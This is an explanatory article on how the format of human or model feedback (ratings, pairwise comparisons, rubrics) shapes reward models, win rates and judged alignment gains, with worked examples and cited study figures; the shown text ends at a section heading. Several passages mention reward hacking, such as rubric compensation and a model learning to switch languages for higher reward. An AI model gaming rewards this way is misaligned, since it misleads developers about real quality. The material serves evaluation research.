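# Testing whether alignment gains hold up when the evaluation format differs from the training feedback

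## Feedback formats, reward models and win rates

Developers of chat assistants have people, or other language models standing in for people, judge the answers their model writes, then tune the model to make answers like those judged favourably more likely. When people do the judging, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a book-length introduction. Checking whether the tuning worked usually means collecting more judgements. Evaluators often ask judges the same kind of question that was used in training, which can make the improvement look larger than it would if they had asked in some other way.

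The way of asking is the feedback format (some papers write "protocol"). The formats that matter here are ratings, comparisons and rubrics.

### One prompt judged in each format

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and a model writes two answers. Answer A is "Air scatters blue light more than red, so blue reaches your eyes from every part of the sky." Answer B is "It comes from Rayleigh scattering in the atmosphere."

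A rating is a score for one answer seen alone. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used a scale from 1 to 7 and told judges to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own subjective view. A judge might give A a 6. The same judge, seeing B at another time without A beside it, might well give B a 6 too, because B is correct and to the point. This format is also called "pointwise" or "absolute", and many papers use the term "Likert scores", after the psychologist Rensis Likert.

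In a comparison, the judge sees both answers together and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of calling them equal. Here the judge would probably pick A, because it explains something that B only names. The order of the answers can sway language models used as judges, so Bansal and colleagues showed their judge each pair twice, once in each order, and recorded "equal" if the choice flipped. Comparisons can also record how much better one answer is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie option. A comparison on such a scale produces a single number, so it looks like a rating in a spreadsheet even though the judge saw both answers.

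A rubric is a checklist for one particular prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks. In the work of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model drafted 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, working from a reference answer, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A small rubric for the sky question, with the same weights, could look like this:

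| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes the colour to scattering in the air | 1.0 | met | met |
| Says that blue and red light behave differently | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Mentions Rayleigh | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Avoids the claim that the sky reflects the sea | 0.9 | met | met |
| Weight earned, out of 2.9 | | 2.6 | 2.2 |

All three verdicts are valid: the ratings are tied, A wins the comparison, and A leads by a moderate margin on the rubric.

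### From judgements to a training signal

Tuning requires a score for every answer the model generates, far more than people can judge. Researchers therefore usually use a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that makes it output a single number for a prompt and answer instead of text. They train it on the judgements they have and use it to score the remaining answers. The training method depends on the feedback format.

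With ratings the task is regression. Bansal and colleagues first rescaled each rating to lie between 0 and 1. The simplest way to do this is to subtract 1 and divide by 6, which turns a 6 into 0.83. Write a′ for the rescaled rating, f(x, y) for the reward model's output on prompt x and answer y, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is the squared error:

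loss = (σ(f(x, y)) − a′)²

If the reward model currently outputs 1.0 for answer A, σ converts that to 0.73. The target is 0.83, so training raises the output slightly. Answer B has the same target, so this reward model learns to score the two answers alike.

For comparisons the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden strength r and that the judge's choices reflect these strengths with some noise. Lambert derives the training loss from it in a few steps. The probability that a judge picks A over B is

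P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

and maximising the likelihood of the choices that judges actually made is the same as minimising

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

averaged over all pairs. Say the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. It then puts the chance that a judge picks A at 69%. The loss is 0.37 if the judge did pick A and 1.17 if the judge picked B, so a surprising choice moves the model much more than an expected one.

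This formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A reward model trained this way learns which answer is better and roughly by how much, but not whether either answer is good. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer may be the less incorrect of two wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues also removed every "equal" pair before training, because a model can't learn from ties with this loss. The regression loss can use them, since two answers that both scored 6 are still two useful data points.

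The training loss does not reliably indicate the feedback format. Some teams collect ratings and then turn them into pairs, for instance by matching the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, and train with the Bradley–Terry loss. The feedback format is still a rating, because the judges saw one answer at a time.

Rubrics mostly do without a reward model. A language model acting as judge checks each criterion, and Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward as

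reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Answer A earns 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 and answer B 2.2/2.9 = 0.76. The division keeps long and short rubrics on one scale.

Papers differ in how they treat pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues word them positively, as in the table, so that avoiding the error earns credit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow negative weights for undesirable properties, give credit when the answer avoids them, and divide by the sum of the absolute weights. For the sky question, this gives the same scores of 0.90 and 0.76. The formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts the weight of any pitfall the answer falls into, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The same verdicts then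 give 0.85 and 0.65. The answers keep their order here, but the gap grows from 0.14 to 0.20, so rubric scores from different papers can't be compared without checking their formulas.

All of these are weighted sums, so an answer can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. For example, the false answer "Lord Rayleigh showed that clouds soak up red light and let blue through" fails the essential criterion but meets the other three, so it scores 1.9 out of 2.9. The true answer "The air scatters sunlight" also scores 1.9, because it meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats this compensation as an opportunity for reward hacking, which means raising the training reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure.

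Two variants are hard to assign to a single format. In the first, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and then gives a single score from 1 to 10, which amounts to a rating made with a checklist in view. In the second, one of their baselines, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric, and the rescaled rating is used directly as the reward, without a reward model.

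### Two ways to use the signal

The simplest way to use a reward model's scores is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that this does not change the underlying model, only which of its answers the user gets. Bansal and colleagues used this method with n = 64 and a small model called Alpaca-7B. The method is convenient for experiments on feedback formats because two systems can share the same model and even the same candidate answers, and differ only in the reward model that picks among them.

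Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes answers, receives a score for each, and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely, over many rounds. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and a reward of the form

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

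Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the model in training from drifting towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are unreliable. Rubric work tends to use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method related to PPO that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, drew 16 answers per prompt and used GPT-4o-mini to score each one.

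A policy is the system that produces the answers under evaluation, whether a retrained model or a model plus a selection rule. The base model is the model before the step whose effect is being tested. Reinforcement learning probably has more room than best-of-n to exploit quirks of the signal, because it can move the policy to answers the base model would hardly ever produce, while best-of-n can only pick from answers the base model wrote.

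### Computing a win rate

Evaluators commonly report a win rate: the share of prompts on which the policy's answer beats the answer of a fixed opponent, with a tie counting as half a win. For a set of N prompts,

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / N

The win rate can be computed directly from comparisons, because the judge has already picked a winner or declared a tie on each prompt. With ratings, the evaluator collects separate scores for the policy's answer and the opponent's. The higher score wins, and equal scores tie. Bansal and colleagues define both versions this way, which lets them put results from the two formats on one scale. Converting ratings to wins discards the size of the difference, so a 7 against a 2 counts the same as a 6 against a 5.

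An invented example with five prompts shows how far the two versions can come apart. The answers are the same throughout.

| Prompt | Policy's rating | Opponent's rating | Points from ratings | Choice in comparison | Points from comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | policy | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | policy | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | policy | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | opponent | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | equal | 0.5 |
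| Win rate | | | 50% | | 70% |

Wherever the ratings differ here, the judge's comparisons agree with them. The whole 20-point gap comes from prompts 1 and 2, where the ratings tie but the comparisons slightly favour the policy. Had those two comparisons gone to the opponent, the policy's win rate would be 30% by comparison and still 50% by rating. Ties pull a win rate towards 50%, which can overstate or understate how well the policy does.

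In practice, ratings produce more ties than comparisons do. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000 pairs of answers for Bansal and colleagues, its ratings tied on 57.4% of pairs and its comparisons on 47.1%. Human judges, on 500 pairs, tied 40.8% of the time with ratings and 30.9% with comparisons. The researchers attribute this to clustered ratings, since GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a large share of the answers a 5 or a 6. Both answers in each pair came from Alpaca-7B, so there would probably be fewer ties between models of clearly different quality, though the ratings would still cluster.

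Now suppose that the base model scores 40% against the same opponent in both formats. The gain (the policy's result minus the base model's in the same format) is then 30 points by comparison and 10 points by rating. Ties alone produce this difference, since the example involves no training. A smaller gain in a second format is therefore not enough to show that training in the first format inflated the result.

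### Early practice, and the open question

In the first well-known RLHF papers on language models, researchers trained on comparisons and reported both comparisons and ratings. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI taught models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on labellers' choices between pairs of summaries. Their main measure was how often labellers preferred the policy's summary to the one written by the person who posted. Labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, against 43% for a model about ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Summaries from a larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 20% for its imitation-trained counterpart.

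Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt. The researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, 6 to 36 in total, and trained the reward model on them with the Bradley–Terry loss. Their main evaluation was again a comparison, measuring how often labellers preferred a model's answers to those of a fixed 175-billion-parameter baseline. They also collected ratings of overall quality from 1 to 7.

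The summarisation policies did better in both formats, which is mildly reassuring. But neither team trained a second policy on ratings, so their results can't distinguish a real improvement from an advantage that comparison-trained policies have when judges compare outputs.

Here, an evaluation format is matched if it is the same as the format of the training feedback, and held-out if it played no part in training or in choosing between versions of the model. A gain measured in the matched format may not remain in a held-out one, since formats often give conflicting results even for the same pair of answers. In one case, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on rubric rewards and found that strong judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric but preferred the base model when they did not.

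## Measuring how often two formats disagree on the same answers

Before training anything, an evaluator can check how much the feedback format matters for a given judge and set of prompts, using only pairs of answers. The judge rates every answer alone and, separately, compares the two answers in each pair. The evaluator then converts each pair's ratings into a verdict, as for a win rate. A three-by-three table counts the combinations of verdicts from the two formats, with pairs that got the same verdict both ways on the diagonal. If nearly all pairs fell there, a gain measured in one format would carry over to the other.

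### The cross-tabulation

Bansal and colleagues ran this check on answers from Alpaca-7B, which wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged some 42,000 pairs in both formats, with these results in percent of all pairs:

| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Ratings: equal | Ratings: answer 1 | Ratings: answer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: equal | 27.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 47.1 |
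| Comparison: answer 1 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 26.5 |
| Comparison: answer 2 | 15.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 26.4 |
| Total | 57.4 | 21.6 | 21.0 | 100 |

For 500 pairs they also collected judgements from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Four people judged each item in each format, and the table pools three of them (some totals are off by 0.1 because of rounding):

| People | Ratings: equal | Ratings: answer 1 | Ratings: answer 2 | Total |
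|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: equal | 13.3 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 30.9 |
| Comparison: answer 1 | 12.4 | 13.1 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| Comparison: answer 2 | 15.1 | 7.8 | 14.2 | 37.1 |
| Total | 40.8 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 100 |

The diagonals add up to 42.0% and 40.6%, so the formats disagreed on 58% of pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 59.4% for people. The paper's introduction swaps these two disagreement rates. The human rate hardly depended on which three people were pooled, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across four random draws. In a smaller test, GPT-4 had a somewhat lower disagreement rate of 50%.

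### What the 60% consists of

The paper's abstract rounds both rates to 60%, which sounds as if the formats contradict each other on most pairs. Adding up the cells by type gives a milder picture:

| Share of all pairs (%) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 42.0 | 40.6 |
| Ratings tie, comparison picks a winner | 29.7 | 27.5 |
| Ratings pick a winner, comparison ties | 19.4 | 17.5 |
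| Opposite winners | 8.9 | 14.2 |

In about 85% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's disagreements between the two formats, and 76% of people's, one format gives a tie and the other a choice. Some of GPT-3.5-Turbo's ties in the comparison format are choices that flipped when the order of the answers changed, rather than judgements that the answers were equal.

Opposite winners are rare across all pairs only because ties are so common. GPT-3.5-Turbo picked a winner in both formats on 23.2% of pairs, and it picked opposite winners on 38% of those. The figure for people is 34%, and choosing winners at random in one of the formats would give 50%.

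The diagonal needs a similar correction, because two formats with many ties will often both say "equal" by accident. The row and column totals show how often. If GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and comparisons had nothing to do with each other, both would tie on 0.574 × 0.471 = 27.0% of pairs, both would pick answer 1 on 0.216 × 0.265 = 5.7%, and both would pick answer 2 on 0.210 × 0.264 = 5.5%. That makes 38.3% agreement by chance, against an observed 42.0%. Cohen's kappa puts the difference on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

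κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.420 − 0.383) / (1 − 0.383) ≈ 0.06

For people, chance agreement is 33.0% and κ ≈ 0.11. Bansal and colleagues do not report kappas, but both kappas calculated from their tables are close to zero. Counting only pairs where both formats picked a winner raises them to about 0.23 and 0.32, so the formats agree somewhat on which answer is better, but much less on when two answers are equal. These higher figures probably overstate agreement a little, because pairs with a clear choice in both formats tend to be easier.

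Evaluators should report kappa next to the raw agreement rate for any judge. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 language models with human experts on MT-Bench, a standard set of judged answer pairs, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. Chance explains only part of that gap. Their raw figure also leaves out pairs that the humans tied. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, a raw agreement of 85% would correspond to a kappa of 0.70, but they report about 0.48.

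### Why the same format needs a repeat

A low kappa can mean that the format affects the judge's verdicts, or that the verdicts are unstable and would have changed even in the same format. The cross-tabulation alone can't separate these explanations, so an evaluator has to run each format twice on the same pairs and measure how often the verdict changes between runs.

The closest thing to such a control in the study by Bansal and colleagues is agreement between people. They took the majority verdict of three people who had compared a pair, checked it against a fourth person's comparison, and found 62.7% agreement. This looks far better than the 40.6% across formats, but the scoring differs: the 62.7% gives half credit when exactly one side says "equal". Scored that way, agreement across formats is 40.6 + ½ × 45.0 = 63.1%. On this measure, ratings agreed with comparisons as well as one person's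 comparison agreed with other people's. (The measure is also lenient. Unrelated verdicts with the same totals would score about 56%.)

Format may still have made a difference to the human judges. The 62.7% figure uses a single person's judgments on one side, while the 63.1% figure pools three people's judgments on each side, and pooling removes noise. Two pooled sets of comparisons would presumably have agreed more than 62.7% of the time, which leaves some room for an effect of format. But 13 people did all the ratings and 13 others did all the comparisons, so any such effect would also include differences between the two groups.

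The same problem affects a third format that Bansal and colleagues tried, in which annotators saw both answers and rated each from 1 to 7. These side-by-side ratings disagreed with the single ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. The researchers suggest that annotators focus on different qualities when they see two answers. That may be right, but a second round of single ratings might have disagreed with the first nearly as often.

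Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, shows how to build in the control. GPT-4.1 compared answers from two fixed models on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult coding and mathematics requests. Yorke pinned the version of the judge and set its temperature to zero, which should make its output as repeatable as possible. Even so, an unchanged rerun altered the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. Yorke then varied the judge's instructions and measured each change against reruns of both setups:

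excess = D(A, B) − ½ [D(A, A′) + D(B, B′)]

Here D is the share of pairs with different outcomes, A and B are the two setups, and A′ and B′ are their reruns. Yorke varied only the wording of a comparison, but the formula works equally well if A uses ratings and B uses comparisons.

A little algebra explains why this is a sensible thing to subtract. Suppose that on some pair the judge returns verdict k with probability p_k in format A and q_k in format B, independently on each run. Then the expected disagreement across formats is 1 − Σ p_k q_k, the expected disagreement within each format is 1 − Σ p_k² and 1 − Σ q_k², and the excess comes to

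excess = ½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

This excess is zero only if the judge is equally likely to reach each verdict in both formats. Suppose comparisons favor answer 1, a tie and answer 2 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while ratings do so with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The two formats will disagree 66% of the time. Reruns of the same format will disagree 46% of the time for comparisons and 54% for ratings, an average of 50%, so the excess is 16 points and about three quarters of the disagreement between formats is noise. The excess also includes cases where one format is only more consistent than the other, which Yorke deliberately counts as part of the format effect.

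In one of Yorke's tests, the judge received somewhat shorter instructions and had to give a verdict without reasoning first. Outcomes changed on 41.6% of prompts, which is 28.2 points above the average for reruns of the two setups (21.2% and 5.6%). Most of the changes were again into ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts, while only 4.0% of prompts switched winners. So changing the instructions within one format can produce the same pattern that Bansal and colleagues found between formats.

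Their tables don't include the two rerun rates, so nobody can calculate the excess for GPT-3.5-Turbo. If both rates were 21%, as in Yorke's default setup, about 37 of the 58 points would remain. This is only an illustration, because rerun rates vary a lot between judges and setups.

Human judges contradict themselves too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, with 73.9% agreement when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". In the human table above, where people's comparisons had picked a winner, their ratings picked the same one on only about 40% of pairs, mostly because so many ratings tied. The studies differ too much to subtract one number from the other, but the gap between 68% and 40%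 is a reason to think that format affects people's judgments beyond their ordinary inconsistency.

Ratings need their own rerun, and they may well be noisier, because a verdict from ratings depends on two separate scores, either of which can change. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one in five single-answer ratings differs from the judge's most frequent score for that answer when the judge samples at temperature 0.7. If the rate is one in five and errors are independent, both scores take their usual value only 64% of the time.

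Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated both formats 50 times on 29 questions with two small OpenAI models as judges. On average, 13.6% of comparisons differed from the majority verdict for their question. Noise between repeats of the same question made up 44.7% of the variance in ratings. Yagubyan estimates that it takes 11 comparisons per question for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, and that even 50 runs are not enough for the less stable half of the questions. An evaluator who only wants the overall rate of disagreement needs just one rerun of each format over a few hundred pairs, because the errors on single pairs average out.

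Rerunning a judge does not reveal errors it makes every time. In the study by Norman and colleagues, two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test–retest reliability above 0.95 but still strongly favoured one answer position. Comparisons therefore need to be run in both answer orders as well as repeated.

### Ties that better scoring can break

Since most of the disagreement involves ties, it matters whether the tied answers are equally good. Yagubyan suspects that comparisons exaggerate the difference between answers. The two judges picked winners even though their average ratings for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, and neither gap was statistically significant. But Yagubyan had deliberately chosen closely matched answers and had no independent measure of which was better.

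Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, did have reference scores for the answers, and they support the opposite conclusion. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers, both by rating each answer and by comparing the two. Its ratings tied on 59.8% of pairs and its comparisons on 3.9%. On 3,662 pairs, the ratings tied but the reference scores did not. GPT-5's comparisons picked a winner on 97.9% of these, and 78.5% of the picks matched the reference. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for small differences in the reference scores to 94.1% for large ones. Many of the rating ties therefore hid differences that the model could detect when it saw both answers. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, but the comparisons probably would not match them so often if the differences were spurious.

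These tie rates also imply a minimum level of disagreement between formats. Even if every comparison tie were also a rating tie, 59.8 − 3.9 = 55.9% of pairs would be tied in the ratings but not in the comparisons. That is nearly the rate found with GPT-3.5-Turbo, even though GPT-5 is a much stronger judge and rated on a scale from 0 to 100. The wide scale did not help much because GPT-5 used only about 20 of its values.

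*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes ratings more fine-grained by using the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible score before it outputs one. In one of the paper's examples, the judge gave 62% to a score of 3 and 38% to a score of 4. Ordinary scoring returns 3, but the expected value is 3.38. Another answer with 90% on 3 and 10% on 4 would also get a 3, but its expected value is 3.10, so the two answers would no longer tie. TrustJudge combines this method with a 100-point scale. The researchers measure success by the conflict ratio, the share of pairs where ratings and comparisons give different verdicts. A pair counts as a conflict even if one format gives a tie and the other picks a winner, so the ratio equals the off-diagonal share in the tables above.

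| Judge | Conflict ratio, ordinary ratings (%) | Conflict ratio, TrustJudge (%) | Share of conflicts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65 | 29.15 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73 | 23.75 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32 | 14.89 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95 | 22.60 | 19% |

Better scoring thus leaves 64% to 81% of the disagreement in place. The improvement was smaller in a separate test with three judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, where the average ratio fell from 23.3% to 20.6%. Some of the remaining disagreement could be noise, because the judges sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and there is no rerun to compare the ratio with.

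Finer ratings could have resolved at most about half of the disagreement that Bansal and colleagues found, both for GPT-3.5-Turbo and for people. That half consists of pairs where the ratings tied but the comparison did not. Finer ratings would not resolve the reversals, where the two formats favor opposite answers. They would also create new disagreements among pairs that tied in both formats, unless the evaluator treats very small rating differences as ties. Wang and colleagues provide a tolerance setting for this.

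### Close pairs and clear pairs

The conflict ratios start far below 58%, even with ordinary ratings, probably mainly because the answers were different. Wang and colleagues used answers from models ranging from weak to strong and balanced the pairs across quality levels, whereas Bansal and colleagues drew both answers from the same model. When Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B on 120 harder questions, using one criterion at a time (factuality, coherence or helpfulness), its ratio rose to 52.2%. The rate of disagreement therefore depends on both the judge and the pairs, and an evaluator should measure it on pairs like those in the planned evaluation.

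Within each set, the two formats disagree more often on pairs that are hard to tell apart. Bansal and colleagues found that where both formats picked a winner, the ratings were further apart when the formats agreed than when they disagreed. Noise also changes outcomes more often on close pairs. When Yorke reran an unchanged setup, outcomes changed on 43.4% of the prompts that the judge had scored as exact ties in another run, and on about 5% of those with a clear winner.

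Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that errors on close pairs do little harm if the aim is to rank answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two answers differ in strength by Δ, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts, log σ(Δ) and log σ(−Δ), also differ by Δ. Flipping a verdict on a close pair therefore barely changes how well the model fits the data, while a flipped verdict on a distant pair is strong evidence of an error.

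One study tested six judges on school texts and student essays that people had already ranked, swapping the order of each pair to see whether the verdict changed. A judge's consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well it recovered the human ranking. On the closest quarter, the correlation was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero with 12 data points. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on 9% of the closest pairs of school texts, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet it ranked the texts about as well.

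That result concerns answer order rather than ratings versus comparisons, and it comes from educational texts. It still suggests splitting the cross-tabulation by the size of the quality difference, estimated with a stronger judge or several pooled human ratings. Opposite winners on pairs with a clear quality difference would suggest that at least one format is unreliable. The reassurance about close pairs applies less to alignment work, where a policy may be only slightly better than its base model. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more when the compared systems perform similarly.

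Disagreements between the formats change a win rate only if they favour one side. In Bansal and colleagues' tables they hardly do. If answer 1 is treated as the policy's and answer 2 as the opponent's, the policy's win rate under GPT-3.5-Turbo's feedback is 50% in both formats, even though the formats disagree on 58% of pairs. Under human feedback, it is 49.5% by rating and about 47.5% by comparison. This balance is expected because the same model wrote both answers and the numbering is arbitrary. When a trained policy supplies one answer in every pair, the disagreements can favour one side, as they did when Bansal and colleagues evaluated policies trained on each kind of feedback.

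## Why a gain can shrink or reverse when the format changes

A trained policy can gain more in one format than in another if its answers have more of a quality that judges reward more in that format. Suppose tuning makes a policy sound more confident but no more accurate. If confidence sways judges when they compare answers but they hardly notice it when they rate them, the policy's win rate will rise under comparison and stay flat under rating. This explanation works only if judges weight qualities differently depending on the format.

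### What a confident tone is worth in each format

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this by changing one irrelevant quality of an answer at a time, which they call a distractor. The distractors were assertiveness, prolixity (denser and wordier language) and sycophancy (flattering the user). Their judges were a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families.

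The first experiment used answers that a program could check. The researchers wrote 400 prompts, each combining a question with three formatting rules, such as writing in bullet points or including certain keywords. GPT-4 produced answers that followed all three rules, then rewrote them to add a distractor. The judges had instructions to consider only the formatting rules, so the original and the rewrite should have tied. They did in most ratings and in very few comparisons:

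| Judge | Ties in comparisons (%) | Ties in ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5 | 86.5 |

When comparing answers, the judges tended to pick the rewritten one. The larger models were swayed most often by assertiveness, while the smaller ones often preferred wordiness.

The contrast is probably a little less clear-cut than the table suggests. The researchers computed each rating as an average weighted by the judge's probabilities. Two of these averages would almost never be identical, so the researchers presumably rounded them before counting ties. Some of the answers may also have differed in quality. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt forbids the word "no", but the assertive version calls the Arctic "no place for the faint of heart", so a judge that rated both versions equally would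 have missed the violation.

The second experiment used ordinary answers from MT-Bench. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer to add a distractor, and asked the judge again. The rewritten answer then won in about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of ratings. These rates were nearly the same across judges and across all three distractors, which is odd because flattery and dense academic prose are so different. Perhaps any rewrite by a capable model would have had some of this effect, but the experiment did not include a neutral paraphrase as a control. Still, both formats received the same rewrites, so whatever the rewriting changed had more effect in comparisons.

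Ratings might also have flipped less often because they are less sensitive overall. Landesberg found with GPT-5 that many tied ratings hide real differences in quality, and ties can hide biases too. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge speech, describes a judge that gave 84–86% of recordings the same rating with and without added silence. But in direct comparisons, it chose the version padded with silence only about 7% of the time.

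Tripathi and colleagues addressed this worry in a third experiment. They paired an answer that followed all the formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. The judges usually identified the better answer in both comparisons and ratings, especially when the other answer broke several rules. The researchers then made the worse answer more assertive. Accuracy in comparisons fell sharply when that answer broke one or two rules, while accuracy in ratings barely changed. The ratings were therefore sensitive enough to reflect the broken rules, and tone had little influence on them. This is good evidence that judges weigh tone against rule-following differently in the two formats, at least for the two large judges in this test.

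The researchers also showed how such weights can affect a leaderboard by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench more assertive and recalculating the rankings. In the rankings based on comparisons, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B climbed considerably. The rankings based on ratings moved less. But the three lowest-ranked models by rating included GPT-4, widely considered the best of the six at the time, so the more stable ranking was not necessarily more accurate.

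### Each format has its own weaknesses

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better format depends on the answers. They used two sets of answer pairs with known winners. In LLMBar-Adversarial, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks more impressive but does not follow it. RewardBench-Chat contains more ordinary pairs. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge picked the right answer:

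| Judge | Adversarial pairs: ratings (%) | Adversarial pairs: comparisons (%) | Ordinary pairs: ratings (%) | Ordinary pairs: comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

Every judge did worse with comparisons on the adversarial pairs and better with them on the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 36% accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it favored the impressive answer. The gap on adversarial pairs was only two points for GPT-4o, and current judges may be even harder to fool.

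Jeong and colleagues prompted a judge to explain its comparisons, then read 100 explanations that had led to the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the answer it went on to choose but gave the flaw too little weight. Having judges analyse each answer separately before comparing the two raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68% to 78%. Writing the same kind of separate analyses with both answers in view hardly helped, which suggests that the presence of the other answer distorts the judge's reasoning.

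Ratings are more vulnerable than comparisons to anything that shifts the whole scale. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) scored professionally translated versions of the same answers in 23 languages. Average ratings differed by about half a point on a five-point scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian and French near the bottom. With the same pass mark for both languages, one reward model accepted 23% of the English answers in a safety test and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Yet evaluators usually ranked two answers in the same language correctly, often more than 90% of the time.

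Simple algebra explains how both can be true. If an answer's score is its quality q plus a bonus b for its language, then the difference between two answers in the same language is

(q_A + b) − (q_B + b) = q_A − q_B

and the bonus cancels. It does not cancel if the policy answers in Hindi and its opponent in English. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model in training could learn to earn more reward by switching languages. Their orderings come at least partly from reward models, which score answers one at a time, so the results do not show that a judge looking at both answers would be free of language bias. The direction of the bias is also in dispute: *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which judges gave lower ratings to texts in languages with little training data.

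The rating scale itself can also distort scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when a judge chooses from a list of described score levels, its choice can depend on where a level appears in the list. Some of the six judges favoured the first option and others the last. A literature review in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also notes that adversarial answers fool ratings more easily than comparisons, the reverse of what Jeong and colleagues found. The two claims may concern different kinds of attack, one using a phrase that inflates every score and the other an answer that looks better than its neighbour.

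### Joint and separate evaluation in people

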